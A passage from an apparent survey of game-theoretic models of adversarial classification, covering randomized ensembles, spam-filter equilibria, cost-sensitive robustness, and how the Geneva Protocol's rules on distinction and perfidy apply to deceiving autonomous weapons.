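| Images | Network type | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, averaged attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
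| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-20 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

In every row, the pair scores at least 11 points higher than the single network under the averaged attack but lower under ARC. Running the averaged attack from ten random starting points did not make it stronger. The table's comparison is not exact, because the single network faces PGD and the pair faces ARC. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the odds of choosing each network and attacked every mixture with ARC. The defender always did best by choosing the adversarially trained network 100% of the time.

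A mixture can lose even though Pinot and colleagues proved that it wins, again partly because of the attacker's penalty. When he incurs a penalty of λ for each input he changes, their theorem gives the companion a weight of less than λ. An attack that fools only the companion then succeeds with probability less than λ, too rarely to offset the penalty, so he doesn't attempt it. On CIFAR-10, changes within the budget carry no penalty, so he loses nothing by attacking the companion too. The theorem also assumes exact best responses, while training produces only approximate ones.

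The next paper from the same pair, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, works out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps against an attacker with free changes. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change. Mixing helps if and only if

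P > |η₁ − η₂|,

and then the best mixture is a fair coin, with a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier every time. In the three-point example both risks are 1 and P is 1/2, since only the inputs at 0 force the attacker to choose. The formula gives ½(1 + 1 − ½) = 3/4, as before.

Pinot's pairs are very far from meeting this condition. The companion has no resistance of its own, so the attacker can fool it on practically every image, and its risk is about 1. In the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network has a risk of about 0.54, so P would have to exceed 0.46. Only images on which the attacker can fool the adversarially trained network count towards P, so on more than 84% of those images, no single change could fool both networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a large P is hard to achieve in practice because attacks transfer between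 networks.

Even when the condition holds, choosing at random between two classifiers with equal risk can at best halve that risk, and only if no single change to an input fools both.

The 2023 paper also proposes a fix, a training method called BARRE that aims for networks of similar strength. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that its mixtures match the robustness of adversarial training and a leading non-random ensemble with a fraction of the computation, because only one small network runs per input. This is a smaller claim than Pinot's, since randomizing saves computation but no longer improves accuracy under attack.

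### An equilibrium with many errors

An equilibrium does not guarantee the defender a low error rate. For two classes of equal size, Pydi and Jog give the lowest adversarial risk that any decision region can reach:

lowest risk = ½ (1 − D).

D is the share of inputs left unmatched after pairing as many inputs as possible from one class with inputs from the other, where the two in each pair are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can move both inputs in a pair to the point halfway between them, where any label is wrong for one of the two. If 60% of the inputs can be paired, D is 0.4 and even the best possible classifier gets 30% wrong.

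In the three-point example, every +1 input is a distance of 1 from the inputs at 0. With a budget of 1, the attacker can match every +1 input with an input at 0 and move both to the same point, so the lowest risk is 1/2, no better than guessing. With a budget of 0.49, no such pair can meet, and a classifier that assigns +1 to inputs more than 1/2 from 0 makes no errors. At a budget of 0.5, the pairs can just meet, and the lowest risk jumps from 0 to 1/2. An equilibrium exists in all three cases.

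Part of this error comes from the definition of adversarial risk, in which an altered input keeps its original class however far it has moved. Pydi and Jog note that under this definition an attacker can force errors even from a classifier that is perfect on clean data, and that some other definitions avoid this. The definition makes sense for spam, since a spam email rewritten to look like ordinary mail is still spam.

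With more than two classes the attacker can do more damage, because if he brings three equal classes together at one point, the best guess is wrong two times in three. Randomising can also become necessary again, even for a defender who may use any classifier. Suppose three equal classes sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the budget is 0.55. The attacker can make any two classes meet, but not all three, since the centre is about 0.58 from each corner. Wherever two classes can meet, a defender with fixed labels must decide against one of them, so she can fully protect at most one class and her risk is at least 2/3. If she instead tosses a fair coin between the two classes wherever they can meet, each input is wrong at most half the time and her risk falls to 1/2. The attacker can keep it from falling further by sending half of each class halfway towards each of the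 other two. Pydi and Jog said it was unclear how to extend their result for two classes. It does not extend to three, because the equilibrium in this example is mixed.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, allow any number of classes and let the classifier output a probability for each one. They find the lowest risk that any such classifier can reach, which is a lower bound for every network. Earlier work had done this for the 0-1 loss, which counts errors. They extend it to other losses, including cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which most networks are trained to minimise. In small experiments, bounds derived for cross-entropy were tighter than those adapted from the 0-1 loss.

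The bound is also easier to compute than the original problem is to solve. For a finite set of examples, computing it is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also global. When there are many classes, considering only small groups of them that meet at a point, such as pairs and triples, still gives a valid but looser bound.

Such a bound helps interpret results like the 45.66% in the table. If the lowest possible risk for those images were close to 54%, better training could hardly help, and if it were close to zero, nearly all the errors would come from the network. But a bound computed from a sample tends to be too low for the whole population, because a few thousand images contain fewer close pairs than all the images the classifier will ever be given.

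## Games in which attacker and defender pay different costs

Few real attackers want only to make the classifier wrong, as the attacker in the worst-case game does. A phisher wants money from stolen accounts, while the email provider wants to catch most spam and block almost no legitimate mail. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives this example and argues that a defender who prepares for the most harmful attack possible is often too pessimistic. Two losses in particular keep the game from being zero-sum, because neither is a gain for the other side: the attacker's extra work or lost earnings from disguising attacks, and the harm that false alarms do to the defender.

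In the models below, both sides choose at the same time.

### Filters trained for an equilibrium

In the game that Brückner and colleagues study, the defender gives each feature of an email a weight, and her filter blocks any email whose weighted sum w·x is positive. The other player stands for all senders, honest and dishonest, and changes each email xᵢ into a new version x′ᵢ. In the simplest version, with n emails, each side minimises its own cost:

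defender: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_D × ½‖w‖²

sender: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, −1) + ρ_A × (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The true class yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and ℓ is a smooth approximation of the error count. The defender's loss is high when the score disagrees with the true class, while the sender's loss is high whenever the filter blocks an email of either class. ρ_A sets the sender's penalty for altering mail, and ρ_D sets the defender's penalty for large weights, which stops the filter from relying heavily on a few words.

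This game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if the losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), the penalties are strongly convex, and both sides choose from bounded, convex sets. Each side then has exactly one best response to each choice the other makes.

There may still be several equilibria, and that matters because the two sides cannot coordinate. If each plays its part in a different equilibrium, the combination can be arbitrarily bad for both, as when one driver keeps left and the oncoming driver keeps right. Brückner and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium under three further conditions:

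- The two losses have the same curvature at every score. This holds if both sides use the logistic loss, a standard choice. Brückner and colleagues call it a crucial restriction.
- The penalties are large enough in combination. For the logistic loss and the costs above, ρ_D × ρ_A must be at least 1.
- The price of altering one email does not depend on what happens to the others. The theorem can do without this if both sides give each email the same importance.

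The second condition means that if mail is easy to alter, the defender must keep her weights small. Otherwise a small change in the mail could cause a large change in the filter, which could cause another large change in the mail, and the game might have more than one equilibrium. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of an earlier version of the theorem, published in Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009).

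To test whether the condition matters in practice, Brückner and colleagues ran two solvers from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. When the condition held, the solvers always reached the same equilibrium. They still did so when ρ_D × ρ_A was a quarter of the required value. With much smaller values, some runs did not converge or ended in different equilibria.

They then compared the equilibrium filter with ordinary logistic regression on four email collections. The simulated attacker either left his mail unchanged or altered it according to his equilibrium strategy. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that was spam. A perfect score is 1.

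| Emails | No attack, ordinary filter | No attack, equilibrium filter | Attack, ordinary filter | Attack, equilibrium filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 (public test set) | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The equilibrium filter does worse without an attack and better under one, and this trade-off varies a lot between datasets. On the provider's mail, it loses 0.033 without an attack and gains 0.013 under attack, so it is worth using only if attacks occur more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, the break-even rate is about 14%.

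Brückner and colleagues also ran a test without a simulated attacker, training filters on old mail and testing them on later mail in date order. The equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 periods and significantly worse in 5. Against a worst-case filter, designed for a spammer who may delete up to 25 words per email, the counts were 57 and 5.

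That is decent evidence for modelling an attacker with limited aims, but it does not show that spammers were playing the equilibrium. Mail changes for many reasons over several years, and a filter trained to handle change may do better whatever the cause. The equilibrium filters had little advantage on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months. Their advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

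Treating all senders as one player did little harm on the provider's mail, even though most honest senders never try to get past a filter. The equilibrium attack added about 22 words to the average spam email and deleted about 31, but changed fewer than two words in the average legitimate email.

### Thresholds on what an attack earns

The defender in that game must use a filter with a fixed form, a weighted sum. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, she may use any rule at all. A user is an attacker with probability p, and otherwise behaves at random in a way both sides know. An attack v earns the attacker R(v) even if the defender catches him, and getting caught costs him c_d. Their payoffs are

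attacker: R(v) − c_d × 1{caught}

defender: −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p)/p] × c_fa × (chance that she flags an ordinary user),

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. The defender gains c_d from a catch because it spares her future attacks. Spam filtering does not fit this model, because an email that nobody sees earns nothing. Malicious apps fit better, since they can make money from adverts or stolen data until the app store removes them.

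Suppose one app in five is malicious, a ban costs the app's developer 4, and a false alarm costs the store 2 (these numbers are invented). Malicious apps can be cautious, greedy or blatant, and legitimate apps sometimes resemble each type.

| Behaviour | Earnings | Share of legitimate apps | Chance that the store flags it | Share of malicious apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 60% | 0% | 20% |
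| Greedy | 2 | 30% | 25% | 60% |
| Blatant | 3 | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The last two columns show the equilibrium. No single rule can be an equilibrium strategy, because the best responses cycle, as they did with the strict and lenient filters.

The attacker will randomize only among attacks with the same expected payoff, so the risk of getting caught must rise with earnings. If a ban costs him 4 units, each extra unit of earnings must add 25 percentage points of risk. The store can create this pattern by randomizing among earnings thresholds. It flags nothing half the time, only blatant apps a quarter of the time, and both greedy and blatant apps the remaining quarter. The paper's first theorem is that the defender never does better with more complicated rules, so with 100 possible attacks it needs to consider only 101 thresholds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

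The attackers' shares must leave the store indifferent between flagging and not flagging greedy apps, which means its gain from catches must equal its loss from false alarms. The same holds for blatant apps. Attackers therefore submit greedy and blatant apps, the more profitable kinds, in the same ratio as legitimate developers do, here three to one. The rest of the attackers' apps are cautious, and the store never flags cautious apps.

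At this equilibrium the store catches 25% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 12.5% of legitimate ones, and each attacker gets a payoff of 1. If the penalty for a false alarm were 3 instead of 2, the store would catch only 7.5% of malicious apps, and each attacker's payoff would be 2. In the paper's simulations, attackers' payoffs also rise in steps as the false-alarm penalty increases.

Finding every equilibrium of a nonzero-sum game is usually hard, but this game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The cost of false alarms depends only on the defender's rule, so adding it to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's choices. With that term added, the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss.

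Linear programming is a standard way to solve zero-sum games, but the paper's algorithm is faster because it uses the structure of this one. It tries each attack level as the place where flagging starts. Each threshold above that level gets a fixed probability, the step in earnings divided by c_d. The remaining probability goes either to flagging nothing or to a threshold at the starting level. The algorithm keeps the mixture with the best guaranteed payoff for the defender, then computes the attacker's shares. In the example, when the remaining probability goes to flagging nothing, the store's guaranteed loss per malicious app is 2 if the thresholds start at greedy apps, 2.2 if they start at blatant ones and 3 if it never flags. Putting the remaining probability on a lower threshold does worse. When two mixtures tie for best, every blend of them is also an equilibrium.

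### Judging a source by many observations

The app store judges each app from a single behaviour, but some defenders can watch an account or a sensor for a while before deciding whether an attacker is behind it. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) models this second case. A normal source produces n independent observations from a known distribution p. An attacker instead produces them from a distribution q, chosen from a permitted set that excludes p, at a cost c(q). The attacker's payoff is the probability that the defender misses him, minus c(q). The defender minimises a weighted sum of the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm.

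As the number of observations n grows, the defender's error at equilibrium falls to zero, because the attacker's distribution always differs from p and enough observations will reveal the difference. Once detection is nearly certain, he gains little from costly disguise, so his choice moves towards q*, the distribution with the lowest cost to him. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that the error shrinks exponentially, at the same rate as in a statistical test between p and q* with no strategic opponent.

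In one example, a normal source produces a 1 with probability 0.5, and the attacker's lowest-cost option produces a 1 with probability 0.8. The exponential rate at which the error falls approaches 0.054 per observation, so about 13 further observations halve the error.

The result on the rate holds only if p is far enough from every distribution the attacker may use, relative to its distance from q*. In a second example, q* produces a 1 90% of the time, but the attacker can lower this to as little as 60% at a cost. Imitating p closely is then worth the cost even when n is large. The error still falls, but at a rate of about 0.032 instead of 0.111, so halving it takes about 22 observations instead of 6.

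So a patient defender wins this game in the long run, whereas the store never does. But Yasodharan and Loiseau fix the number of observations and count only the final decision. The theorem does not cover a fraudster who leaves the defender few observations, either by doing his damage early or by dropping each account after a few actions.

### When a robust model is worth deploying

For image classifiers the defender's cost takes another form, since adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, ask when that price is worth paying. Their defender chooses between an ordinary model and a robust one, and their attacker either attacks or refrains. If a share ρ of all inputs are attacks, a model's rate of correct answers is

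(1 − ρ) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + ρ × (accuracy on attacked inputs).

Suppose the ordinary model classifies 95% of clean inputs and 5% of attacked ones correctly, and the robust model 87% and 45%. The robust model is then 8 points less accurate on clean inputs and 40 points more accurate on attacked ones. The two models have the same overall accuracy when the share of inputs that are attacked, ρ, is 8/(8 + 40), or about 17%. This happens to match the break-even share that Samsinger and colleagues calculate for a well-known adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For a second family of networks, they find a share of about 10%.

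The attacker has a break-even point too. An attack pays if its success rate exceeds

μ = (cost of making it + penalty for failure) / (gain from success + penalty for failure).

If the two models cost the same to run, the equilibrium depends on μ and on the largest share of inputs that the attacker can reach.

| Attacks pay against | He can reach less than the break-even share | He can reach more |
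|---|---|---|
| Both models | Never defend; he always attacks | Always defend; he always attacks |
| The ordinary model only | Never defend; he always attacks | Both sides mix |
| Neither model | Never defend; he never attacks | Never defend; he never attacks |

"Always defend" here is a response to an attacker who always attacks. A defender would choose the robust model regardless of the attacker's behavior only if that model were also cheaper to run, by enough to make up for its errors on clean inputs.

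In the mixed case, with μ at 0.75, the defender uses each model half the time, so attacks succeed exactly 75% of the time. The attacker alters 17% of all inputs, so one input in eight is a successful attack. At this attack rate, both models classify 80% of inputs correctly, and the defender does equally well with either.

Samsinger and colleagues doubt that the mixed case matters much in practice. Failed attacks usually go unpunished, so μ is close to zero and attackers attack every input they can reach. The share they can reach may be as low as 1%, in which case the defender should keep the ordinary model and accept the attacks. This advice depends on their assumption that an error on an attacked input costs no more than any other error. If it cost ten times as much, the break-even share in the example would drop from 17% to about 2%.

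### How much each side must know

Except where observations accumulate, these models predict a steady level of successful attack that depends on the costs, with neither side giving up. They show no cycling partly because each side moves only once, and they do not explain how two real opponents would reach the equilibrium.

All four models also assume that each side knows the other's costs. The mixed equilibria are fragile when that assumption fails, and the dangerous mistake for the defender is to overestimate the attacker's costs. Suppose she uses each model half the time because she believes that μ is 0.75. If μ is really 0.70, every attack is profitable. An attacker who can reach 45% of inputs (a share that Samsinger and colleagues use for illustration and call very high) will attack all of them, and the defender's rate of correct answers falls from 80% to 61%. If μ is really 0.80, he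 does not attack and her rate rises to 91%.

The defender in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* is better protected, because her equilibrium mixture guarantees her equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does. Suppose banned app makers can easily open new accounts, so they lose 3 from a ban rather than the 4 the store assumes. Blatant apps now give attackers the highest payoff, so every attacker makes one. The store catches half of them instead of a quarter. It wrongly predicted what attackers would do, but its loss is still 2.

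That guarantee depends on the assumption that an attack harms the store exactly as much as it benefits the attacker. If a blatant app did 10 units of harm while earning the attacker 3, the equilibrium would be the same, but the store would lose 3.4 at the equilibrium and 9 if every attacker were blatant.

The outcome also depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier. In one of the paper's simulations, the defender's payoff rises when she secretly starts using a second feature. Most of the gain disappears once the attacker knows about the feature and both sides adjust.

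Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_A, the spammers' cost of altering mail, by checking which value worked best on 400 emails newer than the training set. The choice made almost no difference on those emails but mattered much more on the later test mail. They concluded that ρ_A is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the future or outside knowledge of the spammers. For logistic regression they fixed ρ_A at 8, which did well on the 400 emails across many settings of ρ_D, and the equilibrium filter performed best in the tests on later mail. A rough guess at the spammers' costs was enough to improve the filter, even though they could not confirm the guess from the data.

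## Unequal errors and the law of armed conflict

A false alarm from a system that selects military targets can kill a civilian, while one from a spam filter makes somebody miss an email. The targeting system's owner may therefore treat a false alarm as hundreds of times worse than letting a hostile vehicle pass. Statisticians have a simple rule for handling errors that are not equally harmful, but it assumes that nobody is trying to exploit it.

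### The threshold

Suppose a classifier gives probability p that an object is hostile. If the defender acts and the object is harmless, she pays C_FP, the cost of a false alarm. If she holds back and it is hostile, she pays C_FN, the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN, so she should act only if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

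The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 when they are equal, and 0.909, 0.990 and 0.999 when a false alarm is 10, 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a miss. Lecture slides from LMU Munich derive such rules by choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, and credit Charles Elkan with the point that the best choice may be the less probable class. Each cost is measured relative to the outcome of the correct decision. The 2004 spam filter was also given points for correct verdicts, so its threshold odds were 5.5 to 1 at a penalty of 10.

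A higher threshold makes it easier for the opponent to evade the classifier. Suppose an undisguised vehicle's appearance implies odds of 10,000 to 1 that it is hostile. If the threshold is 10 to 1, the crew must disguise the vehicle well enough to cut those odds a thousandfold. If the threshold is 1,000 to 1, a tenfold cut is enough. Once many crews do this, far more of the objects just under the threshold are hostile than the classifier's probabilities suggest, because it was trained before anyone had a reason to disguise vehicles that way.

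### How the opponent uses the cost of false alarms

The strict/lenient filter game gives the size of the effect. Let the false-alarm cost of a strict filter be F instead of 3, and let q again be the probability that the attacker is bold. The defender's expected loss is F + 2 − 2q with a strict filter and 2 + 8q with a lenient one. The two are equal at

q = F/10, with a loss of 2 + 0.8F.

The attacker is bold more often as F, the weight the defender gives to false alarms, increases. At F = 5 he is bold half the time and she loses 6, and at F = 9 he is bold 90% of the time and she loses 9.2. Above F = 10 she never uses the strict filter, he always attacks boldly, and she loses 10.

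Her own strict share stays at 8/15 for every F between 0 and 10, so bystanders suffer as many false alarms when she sets F at 9 as when she sets it at 1. A game with only two filter settings exaggerates this, and in the app-store example a higher false-alarm penalty did make the store flag less. Still, a defender who gives more weight to harm to bystanders can't assume that they will suffer less of it.

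### Training against the errors that matter

The threshold takes account of unequal costs only after training. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, build them into the training itself. Their cost matrix has an entry C for every ordered pair of classes, recording how much it harms the classifier's owner if an attacker turns an input of the first class into one that the classifier reads as the second. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus, for each input, a term proportional to

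α × log( 1 + Σ C × exp(−J) ),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes that carry a cost. J is a guaranteed minimum for the margin by which the true class beats a given wrong class, whatever the attacker does within his budget. If J is positive, no permitted change can cause that error. Pairs with a high cost and a low J dominate the sum, and pairs with zero cost drop out of it. The number α sets how much robustness counts against accuracy on clean inputs.

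Zhang and Evans compared this with training that treats all errors alike, on MNIST handwritten digits (with a budget of 0.2 of the brightness range) and on CIFAR-10 (budget 2/255). The figures are the percentages of inputs that they could not guarantee were safe from the errors in question.

| Errors that count | All errors alike | Cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 read as a 9 | 10.08 | 1.02 |
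| Any other digit read as a 1 | 2.23 | 0.14 |
| An odd digit read as any other digit | 14.45 | 9.97 |
| An animal read as a vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 16.67 | 7.42 |

In the second row, the number of unprotected digits fell from 198 to 12 out of 8,865. Error on clean digits barely changed, and in the animal test on CIFAR-10, error on clean images fell from about 32% to about 27%. The gains shrink as more kinds of error count, from about 90% with one pair of digits to about 30% with half of all possible pairs, because there are fewer unimportant errors to ignore.

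These are worst-case guarantees, so real attacks within the budget might succeed on fewer inputs. Zhang and Evans call both collections toy datasets with no obvious security costs, and their method works only on small models and simple attacks. The choice of costs also creates a strategic problem. An engineer might assign a high cost to mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher and a low cost to the reverse. If the second cost is too low, the opponent gains by making launchers look like ambulances.

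### The rules in the treaty

A defender using weapons isn't free to choose how much weight to give a false alarm. The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, whose text is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a defender who fires on a suspected target is legally carrying out an attack.

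- Distinction (Articles 48 and 51(2)): the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives and may not make civilians the object of attack.
- Doubt (Articles 50(1) and 52(3)): a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. If there is doubt whether a house, school or place of worship is contributing to military action, the presumption is that it isn't.
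- Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)): an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions (Article 57): planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
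- Perfidy (Article 37): no one may kill, injure or capture an adversary by inviting his confidence that the law protects somebody and intending to betray it. Feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status are examples. Camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation are lawful ruses.

Of these, only proportionality weighs civilian harm against military gain, and it covers only incidental harm from attacks on military targets. Under the cost formula, a defender who considers a false alarm 100 times as bad as a miss has a firing threshold of 0.990. She then learns that the suspected target may be a missile launcher about to fire on a city. If that makes a miss 100 times worse, her threshold falls to 0.5, and she may fire at something that is as likely as not a school bus. The rules on distinction in Articles 50 and 52 make no such allowance for the value of the target. They also don't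 quantify "doubt", and the duty to do everything "feasible" to verify targets suggests that some uncertainty will remain, so they don't imply a threshold of 0.999.

Under Article 51(8), a party must also still respect its obligations towards civilians when the other side breaks the rules, and Article 51(6) bans reprisals against civilians. The defender therefore can't deter abuse by threatening to drop her own restraint.

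### A limit in place of a price

This makes the law closer to a constraint than to a price: the defender does the best she can among the choices the law leaves her. Take the filter game with the original false-alarm cost of 3, and suppose a rule caps strict filtering at 40% of cases. A bold attack now earns the attacker 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 10 = 4, which is more than the 2 he gets by hiding, so he always attacks boldly. The defender does best to be strict as often as the rule allows, and her loss is

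0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2,

compared with 4.4 without the cap.

A cap on how often the defender may be strict has no effect above 53%, because she is strict only 53% of the time without it. Just below 53%, her loss jumps to about 6.3, and it rises by another 0.7 for every ten percentage points the cap is lowered. A 40% cap cuts false alarms by a quarter, which a penalty on them could not do in this game. The attacker's payoff also doubles, from 2 to 4.

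Heavier penalties did not change the attacker's behaviour in the original game, but they do when strict filtering is capped. With a cap of 40%, doubling his loss when caught from 5 to 10 makes bold attacks worth exactly 2, the same as hiding, and the defender can get back to a loss of 4.4. So a defender who must limit how often she acts has a strong interest in raising the penalty for each failed attack.

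Real rules apply to each decision and do not set a quota, so the 40% figure is a stand-in. Under the real rules too, an opponent who can create doubt can make a law-abiding defender hold her fire. The treaty counters this by imposing duties on the opponent. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while preparing and carrying out an attack, though Article 44(3) lets those who cannot do so keep their combatant status if they carry arms openly. Article 51(7) forbids using civilians as shields. The treaty also bans perfidy, but lawyers disagree about whether the ban applies when the party deceived is a machine.

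### Disguise aimed at a machine

Some cases look easy to decide from the text of the law. A pattern that stops a tank's camera from detecting soldiers is much like camouflage. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks Article 38, which bans improper use of protective emblems, whether the observer is a person or a machine. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, describes a harder case in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). Soldiers wear specially patterned sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff, though a human would see soldiers in sunglasses. They then walk up to the tank and destroy or capture it.

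Price (2020) argues that perfidy requires deceiving a human. Article 37 refers to leading an "adversary" "to believe" something, and in his view people fight wars and computers have no beliefs. He adds that the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". His test case is malware that a victim's pacemaker accepts as a genuine update from its civilian manufacturer. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that killing an official this way would be perfidious. Price sides with the minority who disagreed. He also worries about the practical effect of the majority view, because most of cyberspace is civilian and nearly any covert operation there has to resemble civilian traffic.

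Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, calling their capacity to be deceived in the legal sense "highly limited, if not impossible" under current understandings. Less than a year later she, Kwik and Samuel White argued the opposite in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They treat reliance functionally, so a system that withholds fire because a signal marks a target as protected has relied on that signal, whether or not it believes anything. They conclude that deliberately simulating protected status to a machine and then exploiting its restraint to harm people is already perfidy under Article 37.

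Their main reason is what they call the compliance paradox. The more reliably a military's systems respect protected status, the easier they are for an unscrupulous enemy to exploit. If the law tolerates this exploitation, states have an incentive to build systems that ignore signals of protected status. A defender using the capped filter faces the same pressure, since all of its extra loss comes from keeping to the limit.

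Price's reading fits the wording of the rule better, but White, Kwik and Velenczei's fits its purpose better. Price replies that other rules already serve that purpose. For emblems he is largely right, although the Tallinn experts also split on whether an email from a false Red Cross address counts as misuse. Those rules don't cover a pattern that resembles no emblem and that only a classifier labels "medical". His claim that judgements about protection belong to the responsible commander also fits a pacemaker better than a weapon that withholds fire by itself.

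Even on the functional reading, the prosecution would have to prove intent. Kwik points out that the side wearing the sunglasses can't see the tank's output. That side's engineers may have searched for any pattern the tank would not shoot at, and may know only that this one works. Article 37 is also narrow, covering only deception used to kill, injure or capture. A soldier who fools a drone merely to survive does not breach it, though he may breach another rule.

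An opponent can also make civilians look like combatants. Researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier consistently took for a rifle. Kwik imagines an army handing out such turtles in an occupied town so that the occupier's sentry guns shoot the townspeople and public outrage forces the guns out of service. Here the attacker wants a false alarm, a goal that none of the payoffs in the filter game include. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles is itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the enemy's guns. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik bases the allocation of responsibility on foreseeable harm. By contrast, the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* suggests that deflecting a weapon without directing it at another target is hard to call an attack.

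### Civilian harm as a number

One argument for putting civilian harm into a payoff matrix is that any rule for when to fire already gives it an implicit weight. A system that fires when the probability that a target is lawful reaches 0.95 treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, even if nobody chose that ratio. A system trained to count all errors alike treats the two as equally bad. Writing the ratio down lets commanders and lawyers dispute it and engineers check it for consistency. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) shows how to avoid cost matrices that are economically incoherent.

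The first argument against assigning a finite loss to firing on a civilian is that a valuable enough target would then justify firing on people who are probably civilians, which the presumption of civilian status in Article 50 rules out. The people harmed are also not players in the game, so their harm enters the defender's payoff only as far as she chooses to count it. And "excessive" is a judgement about a particular attack on the information available at the time, so a matrix fixed months earlier cannot contain that judgement. *Exercising Cognitive Agency (2025)*, a Harvard Law School publication, holds that people must do the thinking that such obligations require, and takes proportionality as one of its two worked examples.

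The objections are strong against using a number to decide whether to attack at all, but much weaker against using one to rank attacks that have already passed the legal tests. Article 57(3) requires such a ranking. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, planners must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. If one strike would probably kill two bystanders and an equivalent one would probably kill none, planners can prefer the second without an exchange rate between lives and military gain. It is harder to decide when a target is verified well enough to enter the ranking, and the treaty doesn't set that threshold, so someone still has to choose it.

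## Stackelberg prediction games, in which the defender commits first

In the simultaneous games, the spammer writes his mail without seeing the filter. But a real spammer can open an account with the email provider, send himself drafts and see which ones arrive. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that once he can probe the filter like this, playing the Nash equilibrium guarantees the defender nothing. They keep the players and costs of the simultaneous game but have the defender move first, committing to a predictor with weights w and disclosing it. The sender, who still stands for all senders, honest and dishonest, then alters his mail at a cost. The defender anticipates this response when choosing w.

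Liu and Chawla's *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning* (2009) and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton's *Classifier Evaluation and Attribute Selection against Active Adversaries* (2010) present earlier sequential models in which the attacker moves first. The defender then knows how the data will change before she trains, so she faces an ordinary training problem. Brückner and Scheffer object that this order has the attacker disclose his plans to the defender. The order does suit choosing a classifier's attributes, since a word that identifies spam today is of little use if spammers can drop it without losing anything.

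### One optimisation inside another

Write D(w, X′) for the defender's cost and S(w, X′) for the sender's, when her weights are w and he sends the altered emails X′. The defender's problem is

min over w of [ max over X′ in R(w) of D(w, X′) ],

where R(w) is the set of altered emails that minimise S(w, X′).

This is a bilevel problem because R(w) is itself the solution to an optimisation problem. The "max" means that if several replies are equally good for the sender, the defender assumes he picks the one that hurts her most.

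Bilevel problems are hard because the defender has to solve the sender's problem to compute her loss for a single choice of w. They are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Much of the difficulty comes from limits on what the sender can do. For instance, a word count can't fall below zero, so his reply changes smoothly with w until a count reaches zero, where it has a kink that causes problems for gradient-based methods.

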